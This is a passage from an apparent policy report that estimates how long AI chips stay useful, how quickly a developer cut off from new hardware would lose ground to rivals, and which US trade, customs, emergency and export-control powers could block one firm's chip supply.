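The median for notable models is lower because developers trained them on a wider variety of chips, including several unpopular ones that soon dropped out of use.

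Five designs is a small sample, and some of the data are missing. Epoch AI identified the chips used for 64 of 88 frontier models and judged that nine of the other 24 might affect the result. It also gives a count of 149 frontier models without explaining the difference. Leaving out chips still in use could make the median lifespan too low, since those chips may last the longest. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the lifespans look slightly too long.

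The measure also counts from a chip's release, so a developer that receives its chips a year later has one year less of frontier use left. And a single model is enough to keep a chip on the list, even if that model was the tenth largest and the leading developers had already switched to newer chips.

A greater limitation for judging a cut-off is that these developers were mostly free to upgrade. They stopped using old chips because they could get better ones, so their upgrades don't show that the old chips could no longer train a large model. Frontier lifespan also leaves out running experiments and serving customers, where chips may remain useful for years longer.

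### The argument over depreciation

Amazon, Google and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). So does CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, while its competitor Lambda uses five years and Nebius four. But starting in January 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, as Feeley reports in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

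In the same month, Meta instead lengthened the depreciation period for most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. The machines had not changed, but the longer period reduced Meta's depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income.

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips have a much shorter useful life, one to three years, so companies' accounts understate what it costs to stay in business. If Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years, replacing it costs about $13 billion a year, but a six-year depreciation schedule records only half that. He thought that understating these costs helped the largest companies hold prices down while customers were choosing their suppliers. The investor Michael Burry made a similar complaint and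 estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*.

Kshirsagar relies partly on the anonymous Google architect, and the fleet records are strong evidence against the architect's claim. His argument about obsolescence is harder to dismiss. He wrote that Nvidia's GB200 serves models four to five times as fast as an H100, so a three-year-old chip can become uneconomic while it still works.

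Nvidia's chief financial officer has said that A100s, which went on sale in 2020, are still running at full utilisation, according to Zeoli. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and old chips can stay busy even after losing much of their value, because their owners can rent them out cheaply. The research firm Alpine Macro, as summarised by Ma, gave other reasons to expect long lives: better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and serving customers often doesn't require the latest hardware. SiliconANGLE says a GPU typically trains models for two years, serves customers for two more and then does less urgent work. Many of the companies the outlet covers also sponsor it, but it expects the large clouds to settle on five years.

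Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that this sequence works only if old chips have enough buyers and new chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones. Rents should show whether these conditions hold. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 for $1.35. He considered both prices close to operating cost, which is hard to reconcile with Zeoli's figure of $0.40. He also predicted that once Blackwell chips were widely available, running H100s at sites short of power would become untenable at any rent.

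### What happened to prices in 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. By October, H100 rents were 35% higher than in January, and rents for the H200, a version with more memory, were 160% higher, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the older A100 had also risen. Every model the firm tracked rented for at least 9% more than a steady six-year decline would imply. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals and Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, so both have a stake in the market, but both sets of figures show rents rising.

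The oldest chips held their rental prices less well. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for a group labelled "Legacy". The listings behind each median change from month to month, so small movements are unreliable.

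Resale prices show a similar divide by age. Cao and colleagues found that a used H100 cost about $18,500 in March 2026, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $30,000 for a new one in 2023. The 40-gigabyte A100 cost $1,900 nearly six years after release, or 16% of its launch price, while straight-line depreciation over six years would have left about 3%. The V100, two years older, cost $60, less than 1% of its launch price. In these figures, a GPU keeps a good part of its value for several years and then loses almost all of it.

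The 2026 prices suggest a useful life of about six years rather than one to three, but they come from a shortage. Prices from a period when new chips were plentiful would be a better test of the accountants' estimates, especially if owners published how many working chips they retired and why. Feeley would give the most weight to used-chip prices, since managers can't set them.

A developer cut off from new chips faces a shortage. Prices in China, where both Washington and Beijing restrict the supply of American chips, give some idea of how a shortage affects the value of old hardware. Sellers there asked 134,000 yuan for an 80-gigabyte A100 in September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $19,000, more than three times the $5,800 that Cao and colleagues give for a used one. Yet A100s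 there rented for an average of only 6.77 yuan an hour in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). That is just under a dollar, slightly below the American range. Only the purchase price suggests scarcity, so the Chinese market is weak support for the idea that a cut-off makes old chips more valuable.

### The cost of standing still on a fixed power supply

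Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a historical trend that doubles the work per watt about every two years. A developer whose site has reached its power limit can therefore increase its output by replacing old chips.

Suppose a site can supply 100 megawatts to its accelerators, all of them H100s, and take the H100 as the newest chip available at the start. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion operations a second for each watt, so the site can perform

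100 million watts × 1.4 trillion = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

That is about 140,000 GPUs. Now compare two developers with identical sites. One uses a quarter of its power each year for that year's best chips and removes the oldest to make room. The other cannot get new chips, but none of its existing ones ever break. If efficiency goes on rising by 40% a year, their output changes as follows, with the starting level as 1:

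| Years after the cut-off | Work per watt of the newest chips | Output of the upgrading site | Output of the blocked site | Blocked site's share of the upgrading site's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.74 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 4 | 3.84 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 40% |

After two years, for example, half the upgrading site's power still feeds the original chips, a quarter feeds chips that are 1.4 times as efficient, and a quarter feeds chips that are 1.96 times as efficient. The site's total output is 1.34 times its original output (0.5 + 0.35 + 0.49 = 1.34). A developer that replaced all its chips at once would reach 1.96 times. On the same electricity, the blocked developer would have about half that competitor's output, even if none of its hardware failed.

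The gap can be much wider when chips are used to serve customers. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how many AI coding agents a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt its accelerators draw. Wccftech gives figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt for a GB300 rack and 2,600 for the older H200, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Much of the advantage comes from the way the rack links 72 GPUs, which suits very large models.

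That ratio somewhat overstates the newer machine's advantage. Nvidia tuned the GB300 for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might do better with more tuning. The power figure also excludes ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Results vary greatly with the model too. On a different benchmark, Nvidia claims up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt with one large Chinese model and up to 80 times with a larger one.

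Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a less extreme comparison, reporting that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The worked example counts arithmetic operations, so it probably understates what a blocked developer loses in running agents. The developer could recover some of the difference by offering smaller models or slower responses, and by writing better software for its old chips.

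### Which lifetime matters to a state

Depreciation schedules are a poor guide to how a cut-off would affect a developer. A chip works just as well after its book value reaches zero. The schedules also cover whole classes of servers and network equipment, and they reflect managers' expectations for a company that can buy replacements freely.

Even a depreciation schedule of the right length can misstate when a chip loses its value. Zeoli estimates that an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, will earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs. Half of that came in the first two years, because rents were falling. Straight-line depreciation charges the same $6,667 every year.

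The developer's own capacity shrinks as its chips physically fail, but most chips last too long for this to give a state much leverage within months. Their economic lifetime gives the state no more leverage, because a developer that can't get replacements has more reason to keep its old chips running.

Frontier lifetime matters most because it depends on how quickly competitors move to better hardware, which they can keep doing while the developer is blocked. If the developer's best chips had been on the market for a year when deliveries stopped, they would have about three years of frontier use left by Epoch AI's median, and between 1.3 and 3.5 years by its range. The developer might extend that by running more of its old chips together or training for longer. But its disadvantage would begin before that period ended, when competitors installed their next chips, and would grow with every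 delivery they received.

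## How much compute would a developer lose without new supplies?

A simple model shows how much faster a blocked developer falls behind its rivals than it loses its own compute.

### A model of the firm and its rivals

Let S0 be the firm's compute stock on the day deliveries stop, and S(t) its stock t years later. The failure rate, λ, is the speed at which hardware breaks, as a share of the stock per year. The firm can repair a share r of those failures unaided. With no new chips arriving,

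S(t) = S0·exp(−λ(1−r)t)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each month the firm loses the same proportion of whatever stock it still has. A rival that can still buy chips starts with a stock of R0 and grows at a rate g:

R(t) = R0·exp(gt)

The firm's relative standing is S/R, its stock divided by the rival's. Setting this ratio to 100% on the day of the cut-off makes firms of different sizes comparable.

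The studies of hardware failures suggested 9% a year as a cautious upper figure for permanent losses. In the formula that means λ(1−r) = 0.094, because exp(−0.094) is 0.91. The stock then takes a little over seven years to halve (ln 2 ÷ 0.094). At 3% a year it would take about 23 years. At the 9% rate, a spare pool of 5% would let the firm keep its working clusters at full size for about six months.

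The stock would shrink much faster if nodes dropped out at the rates IBM saw and the firm repaired none of them. It would halve in about 34 months at 2% a month, IBM's average, and in a little over 13 months at 5%, the rate in IBM's worst month.

### Why the answer depends on repair

The time for compute to halve is 0.693 ÷ (λ(1−r)), where λ is the failure rate and r is the share of failures repaired. Repairing half of the failures doubles that time, and repairing nine in ten makes it ten times as long. If 2% of nodes fail each month, repairing nine in ten would extend the halving time from 34 months to more than 28 years.

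At the same failure rate, losses also depend heavily on repair. If 9% of GPUs fail permanently each year, an eight-GPU node has an average of 0.75 such failures a year. A firm that stopped using each node after its first permanent GPU failure would lose half its nodes in 11 months, although about 92% of its GPUs would still work. The seven-year figure assumes that technicians salvage the working GPUs.

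Slow repairs also take hardware out of use, even if technicians eventually fix every fault. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the figures Meta uses to plan clusters of 72-GPU racks. Each rack has 36 trays, and a tray runs for an average of 20,000 hours between faults. A fault affecting the whole rack occurs every 10,000 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours.

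If these faults are independent, a rack is incomplete about 4.5% of the time. That would rise to 27% if repairs took a week and 74% if they took 30 days. The two higher figures are too high, because some faults clear automatically, without a technician. But a firm without its vendor's help could still have many incomplete racks while permanently losing few chips.

### How fast rivals are growing

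If rivals double their compute every year, a firm that loses 9% of its compute a year will have 91% of its original compute after 12 months, but the ratio of its compute to its rivals' will have fallen to about 46% of its starting value. After 24 months, those figures will be 83% and about 21%.

Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute available to OpenAI, Anthropic and three developers inside larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates are in H100 equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic compared with an H100, so growth reflects faster chips as well as more of them. The last column shows how a firm losing 9% a year would compare after 12 months with a rival growing at each developer's 2025 rate.

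| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2024 | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Blocked firm's standing after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times | 16% |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times | 20% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times | 24% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1 times | 29% |

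These growth figures are rough. OpenAI's has the best support because it disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Even so, when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from reported cloud spending instead, growth was 3.2 times rather than 4.5. The figures for Google DeepMind are much weaker because the analysts had to judge how much of Google's hardware the lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% interval of about 1.0 million to 2.5 million for the lab at the end of 2025.

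Company disclosures suggest that rapid growth continued in 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the same period of 2026, a 3.8-fold increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. SpaceX's two Colossus sites grew from about 554,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to 1.4 million by mid-2026. SpaceXAI rented part of that capacity to Anthropic but still had about twice as much there as six months earlier.

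Total compute across all users is growing more slowly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts a year's growth at 2.6 times. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI's analysts see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

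Tripling each year is a reasonable assumption for a rival, a little above the latest world figure and just below the slowest of the five developers in 2025. It gives g = 1.10. The blocked firm's relative standing would fall to 30% of its starting level after 12 months and 9% after 24. Its standing would halve in about seven months, while its stock would take seven years to halve. Hardware failures would account for only about 8% of the rate of decline in its standing, and rivals' growth for the rest.

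| Rivals' yearly growth | Standing after 12 months | Standing after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 46% | 21% |
| 2.5 times | 36% | 13% |
| 3 times | 30% | 9% |
| 4 times | 23% | 5% |

A large developer would keep its lead in compute over smaller ones for some time. If OpenAI had been cut off from new chips at the end of 2025 and its rivals had tripled their compute each year, Anthropic would have overtaken it after about four months, and SpaceXAI would have done so after about ten. These times use the middle estimates in the table, so they could be wrong by several months.

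Rivals might also grow faster because they could buy the chips that the blocked firm could not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had been due to receive an eighth of all new chips, redirecting them would give the other buyers about a seventh more. A single rival could gain more than that if a supplier sold it most of the cancelled order.

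### Hardware that has already arrived

Chips already inside the country can still add to the firm's stock after the border closes. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between six weeks and six months after the chipmaker records their sale. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and late that year it said it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new design can make the wait longer. In early 2025, overheating left many of Nvidia's GB200 racks idle in data centres for months.

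By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the average delay between sale and operation was three months, about 16 million of them would have been running. With a six-month delay, it would have been about 12 million. Epoch AI applied its range of delays to Google and Meta and calculated that roughly 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were in operation. It derived these shares from the assumed delays, not from counts of idle machines.

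Suppose a firm has uninstalled hardware equal to 25% of its running stock, the ratio implied by the three-month delay, and all of it is already in the country. Once technicians install it, the firm has a quarter more compute than on the day of the cut-off. If failures then remove 9% a year, its compute would take nearly two and a half years to fall back to the cut-off level. But if rivals triple their compute every year, the extra hardware offsets only about two months of the firm's decline relative to them.

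25% is a generous estimate because chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer. Some of the chips sold may still be at a factory in Taiwan or Mexico, and the host state can stop them before they arrive.

Hardware on order protects a developer less than hardware already delivered. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June 2026 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. A lease adds to the compute stock only if its racks have already crossed the border or still can.

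The firm might also have to keep paying. Reuters reported that about 80% of the at least $518 billion Anthropic expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Whether Anthropic would owe money for hardware that a government had blocked would depend on the terms of each contract.

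### Owners and renters under different cut-offs

The next table assumes that rivals triple their compute each year and that the firm has no spare hardware to install. If the state still allows repairs, the firm and its vendor fix nine in ten of the failures that would otherwise take away 9% of its compute each year. In the worst case for an owner, 5% of nodes fail each month and the firm repairs none.

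| What the state does | Compute left after 6, 12 and 24 months | Relative standing after 6, 12 and 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stops new chips but allows repairs | 100%, 99%, 98% | 57%, 33%, 11% |
| Stops all supplies; the owner salvages every good GPU | 95%, 91%, 83% | 55%, 30%, 9% |
| Stops all supplies; the owner repairs nothing | 74%, 54%, 29% | 42%, 18%, 3% |
| Stops all supplies; a renter's cloud company replaces failed machines from its own fleet | 100%, 100%, 100% | 58%, 33%, 11% |
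| Stops all supplies and ends the renter's contracts | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

If the state stops repairs as well as new chips, it makes little difference to the relative standing of a firm with good technicians, which is 30% after a year instead of 33%. Stopping repairs does much more damage if the firm cannot salvage parts, and the firm then loses a serious amount of its own capacity within a year.

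A developer that rents its compute could lose slightly less of it than one that owns its chips, if its cloud company has enough machines to spare. Replacing 9% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have taken about 157,000 H100 equivalents, or 1% of the world's running total. The large cloud companies have fleets of that size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

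A cloud company may have commercial reasons not to help a developer that can't get new chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from them, according to reports on a leaked version of its share prospectus summarised in RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Other customers also have contracts for the machines the developer would need.

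The state could instead let a developer's existing rental contracts run but ban it from renewing them. Epoch AI cites five years as a typical contract length. A developer that had quadrupled its compute every year would have rented less than 2% of it more than three years before the cut-off, so if all its contracts were for five years, it would lose almost no compute in the next two years. But Anthropic's contracts run from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, so a ban on renewals could remove some of its capacity in the first year.

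### What if hardware fails faster with age?

The formula keeps the failure rate λ constant, but the supercomputer records that Goedecke cites suggest that hardware may fail more often as it ages. In those records, 60% of the GPUs at the top of each cage survived six years. At a constant failure rate, 77% of them would have survived three years, well below the 95% recorded for all the GPUs at that age.

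If the blocked firm lost 9% of its compute in the first year and 18% in the second, it would have 75% of its original compute after 24 months instead of 83%. It would then have 8% as much compute as a rival that tripled its own each year, instead of 9%.

Fast-growing developers would also have mostly new hardware when a cut-off began. OpenAI added about 78% of its end-2025 compute during that year, so two years after a cut-off at that point, most of its stock would have been running for less than three years. Some of it would still have been in the early period when faults are more frequent. A slower-growing firm would have fewer early faults but more old machines.

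### Clusters that need matched nodes

The model adds up working chips as if each were useful by itself. Large training jobs need chips in complete groups, so the capacity available for the biggest job can fall faster than total capacity.

Quirk and colleagues describe a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in four zones of 256 racks each. In the arrangement that gave the most useful training output, the job uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeps the other eight as spares. Each tray holds two GPUs, so a rack can lose four trays and still supply the 64 that the job needs. If nobody repaired any faults, a fifth tray would fail after about four months on average, leaving the rack with too few GPUs. Faults affecting the whole rack would stop some racks sooner.

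The software may also require a fixed number of racks in each group. Suppose it needs groups of 16 (an invented number) and a full zone has exactly 16 groups. If one rack fails and there is no spare, only 15 groups can run, and the job loses 15 working racks along with the broken one. The firm could still use those 15 racks for other work, such as small experiments.

A blocked firm could also reorganise the training job around smaller blocks of GPUs, which need fewer spares but train large models less efficiently. In Meta's calculations, which assume normal repairs, blocks of 18 GPUs produced about 17% less useful output than blocks of 72 when neither had spares inside the blocks. The firm might accept the lower output to keep more of its damaged racks in use.

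The firm's largest training job would lose capacity in steps while rivals built much bigger sites. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or slightly more than tripled each year.

### Moving chips from customers to research

The more compute a developer's customers use at the start, the more it could free for research by rationing them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Moving all of it to research would roughly double OpenAI's research compute.

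Anthropic would gain less from moving compute from serving users to research. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers and about 7% on free users. Moving all of that would increase research compute by about half. These are shares of spending, so the shares of chips may differ.

If rivals triple their compute each year while a firm loses 9% of its own, doubling the firm's research compute would keep its research capacity, relative to theirs, above its level on the day of the cut-off for about seven months. A 50% increase would do so for about four months. Both figures assume that rivals keep devoting the same share of their compute to research, and they exclude gains from better algorithms.

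A developer can't reassign all of its capacity to other work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but other companies also run its models for their own customers on their own clouds. Epoch AI estimates that such services used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may not be able to reassign machines it doesn't control.

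Revenue from customers also pays for a developer's other work. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and a developer that rents its chips would still owe its cloud companies for them if it stopped serving customers. It could more easily start by dropping free users and slowing down its cheapest services, which would free fewer chips but keep most of the income. Either way, it could move each chip to research only once, while its rivals would keep adding new ones.

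## Which powers let a state stop chips reaching a firm inside its borders?

The month-by-month calculations assume that a government can stop one developer's deliveries without stopping its rivals'. No American statute explicitly grants that power. US law provides many ways to tax, delay or block goods, but Congress wrote most of them for use against products, countries or foreign firms. To use them against an American buyer, the government would have to interpret them broadly and then defend that interpretation in court.

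### Tariffs and quotas under Section 232

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has 270 days to investigate the product and report. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to choose a response. The government doesn't have to show that foreign sellers broke trade rules or injured an American industry, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

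The department opened its investigation into chips in April 2025 and reported in December that imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products derived from them threaten national security, because the United States makes too few of its own. On 14 January 2026 President Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25% duty from the following day.

The duty covers very little. It applies to goods under the three tariff codes that carry most AI hardware, but only if they contain a chip within one of two performance bands. In the first band, a chip's "total processing performance" must lie between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit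 operations a second, so it scores

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and its bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second also fits. The second band fits AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the H200's arithmetic speed but slower memory, so it owes nothing, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast for either band.

Hsiao says the data-centre exemption kept the duty off most server imports, but many of them must have fallen outside the performance bands anyway. A GB300 rack, for example, would enter free of this duty even without the exemption. White & Case interprets the measure as a way to collect a fee on H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

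Importers of chips inside the bands can claim one of seven duty exemptions, depending on how they will use the chips. One covers US data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Another covers repairs and replacements in the United States. The rest cover research, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector.

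The Commerce Department also recommended a second phase, with "significant" duties on a much wider range of chips and relief for companies that invest in American production. Its report to the president on data-centre chips was due by 1 July 2026, but the department had not published it when The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* appeared in August. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reports that unnamed sources told Politico that month that the new duties might reach assembled servers and that the January exemptions might not survive. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs. Washington had still not announced the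 wider rates by late November, according to Taiwan's cabinet, cited in the Taiwanese news site udn's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

Even a broad 25% duty would make accelerators more expensive but wouldn't stop imports. Section 232 can also support harsher measures. Jimmy Carter used it to ban oil from Iran in 1979, and Ronald Reagan to ban crude oil from Libya in 1982. A president could probably use it to cap or ban accelerator imports, and might be able to do so within days because Commerce has already made its finding.

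Aiming such a ban at one developer is harder. The oil bans singled out countries. The quota that Lutnick reportedly favours would give each company a duty-free allowance based on the production it has promised in the United States. Taiwan's January trade agreement already sets allowances at 2.5 times a company's US capacity while it builds new plants and 1.5 times afterwards. But these allowances go to chipmakers such as TSMC, not to the developers that use the chips. The 2018 steel tariff is a better model, because the Commerce Department granted exclusions to individual companies that asked for them. A president could ban accelerator imports and then exempt every data centre except those that serve one developer.

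An importer would challenge this in the Court of International Trade, where judges give the president wide latitude. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), an appeals court upheld a doubling of the steel duty for Turkey alone, despite an importer's complaint that singling out one country was arbitrary. The developer would have a stronger case than that importer, because Commerce found that America depends too much on foreign chips. Denying them to one American company while its competitors import freely would not reduce that dependence.

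### Holding goods at the border

Customs officers can act without the president, and much faster. Once an importer presents goods for examination, the officers have five working days to release or detain them. If they have not decided within 30 days whether the goods may enter, the law treats the delay as a refusal. The importer can then file a protest, and can sue if Customs has not granted it after another 30 days. In court, the government must show good cause for not having decided.

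Customs officers can choose whose shipments to examine, so they could open every crate addressed to one firm. They need a legal ground to keep the goods out, such as a false declaration or a counterfeit part. Without one, they can do little more than delay the goods by two or three months.

A steady delay does less damage than a cut-off because the chips keep arriving. Suppose the developer would have tripled its compute each year, but customs holds each of its shipments for two months. Its compute then grows at the same rate but two months behind, so it has 3^(−2/12), or 83%, of what it would otherwise have had. That percentage stays the same for as long as the delays continue. Under a complete cut-off, it would fall to about a third by the end of the first year.

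Forced-labour law gives officers firmer grounds. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made with forced labour, and Customs can detain a producer's goods when it has information that "reasonably but not conclusively" points to such labour. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour. The importer has to rebut this with clear and convincing evidence. The law sets no minimum content, so one capacitor or a little aluminium from a suspect source could hold up a server rack worth millions of dollars.

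The importer can also argue that its goods have no connection with Xinjiang, but that means tracing thousands of components back to their raw materials, which a hostile administration could make very slow. However, the bans apply to producers and places, and rival developers buy the same racks. If Customs detained one firm's racks and released identical ones to its rivals, the records would be good evidence that forced labour was a pretext.

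Section 337 of the same act allows import bans against named firms, but the president can't direct its use. The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, investigates unfair practices in import trade, usually after a company complains that imported goods infringe its patents. Most cases take around a year and a half. If the complaint succeeds, the commission normally bars infringing goods from the companies named in the case, but it can bar them from all companies if a narrower order would be too easy to evade. The president then has 60 days to veto the order for policy reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A chip designer's patent complaint could end in an import ban on Nvidia's products or Google's TPUs, but a government trying to restrain a developer can't count on a patent holder to file one.

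### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 comes closest to letting a US president stop one firm's imports overnight. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but can do so by signing an order, without an investigation or a waiting period. Most US sanctions on named people and companies rest on this law.

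In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling concerned taxation, and the act still lets the president "prevent or prohibit" imports of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. For tariffs, the administration has since turned to other trade statutes, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which is used against unfair practices by foreign countries. Its November proposal for duties on goods from 14 economies exempts servers and chips from all of them except China, according to Mint.

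A server that belongs to a Taiwanese manufacturer until it reaches Texas meets that condition. If the developer has already bought the server abroad, the government would have to find another foreign interest in it, but courts have read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an American charity, because foreigners had an interest in how it used its money.

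The need for a foreign threat is a bigger obstacle, because a government that considers a developer reckless is worried about a domestic danger. It could argue that foreign spies might steal the firm's models, or that foreign customers might misuse them. But it would then have to explain how stopping the firm's chips deals with that threat, since the statute forbids using its powers for any other purpose. Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they are more willing to ask whether a measure fits the law.

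### What export controls can do to an American buyer

The United States is best known for controlling chips through export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover goods, software and technical data that leave the country, and many American or American-derived products that move between or within foreign countries. If Nvidia sells chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Ohio, it is not exporting them. A shipment from Taiwan to the United States is not an export or a re-export under American rules either.

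Current policy protects domestic buyers. Under a January 2026 rule, the bureau will license exports of certain advanced chips to China only if enough remain available in the United States, according to White & Case. Congress considered going further with the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips, but Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort against it in 2025, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

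The bureau can issue a denial order against a firm that breaks its rules, including an American one. The standard terms forbid the firm to take part in exports of controlled goods, and forbid others to export to it or to service exported equipment that it owns. They do not cover purely domestic purchases. A developer under such an order could still buy chips for a data centre in Texas, but could hardly equip one in Norway, and would have trouble sending failed boards abroad for repair. The bureau can normally issue an order only after a violation, but to prevent an imminent one it can issue a renewable temporary order of up to 180 days without hearing from the firm.

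Export rules could do more harm to a developer that designs its own chips. Google must send its TPU designs to TSMC in Taiwan, and sending technical data abroad is an export. If the bureau required a licence for those files and refused it, Google would lose access to chips based on new designs, while Nvidia's customers would be unaffected. TSMC could still make chips from the designs Google had already sent, unless it agreed to stop.

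The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives it. In August 2022, officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed licences to export the A100 and H100, two of its most important products (The Wire China, *Walling Off China*, 2025). Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue in court that a decision exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but it can't challenge the decision just for being poorly reasoned.

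### Could Taiwan or South Korea refuse a named buyer?

Taiwan has its own export licensing system for strategic high-tech goods, and exporters need a permit to ship such goods to any foreign entity on a list it keeps. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list. Its trade officials could also list an American developer, which would then have to contest the decision in Taiwan or persuade an exporter there to do so.

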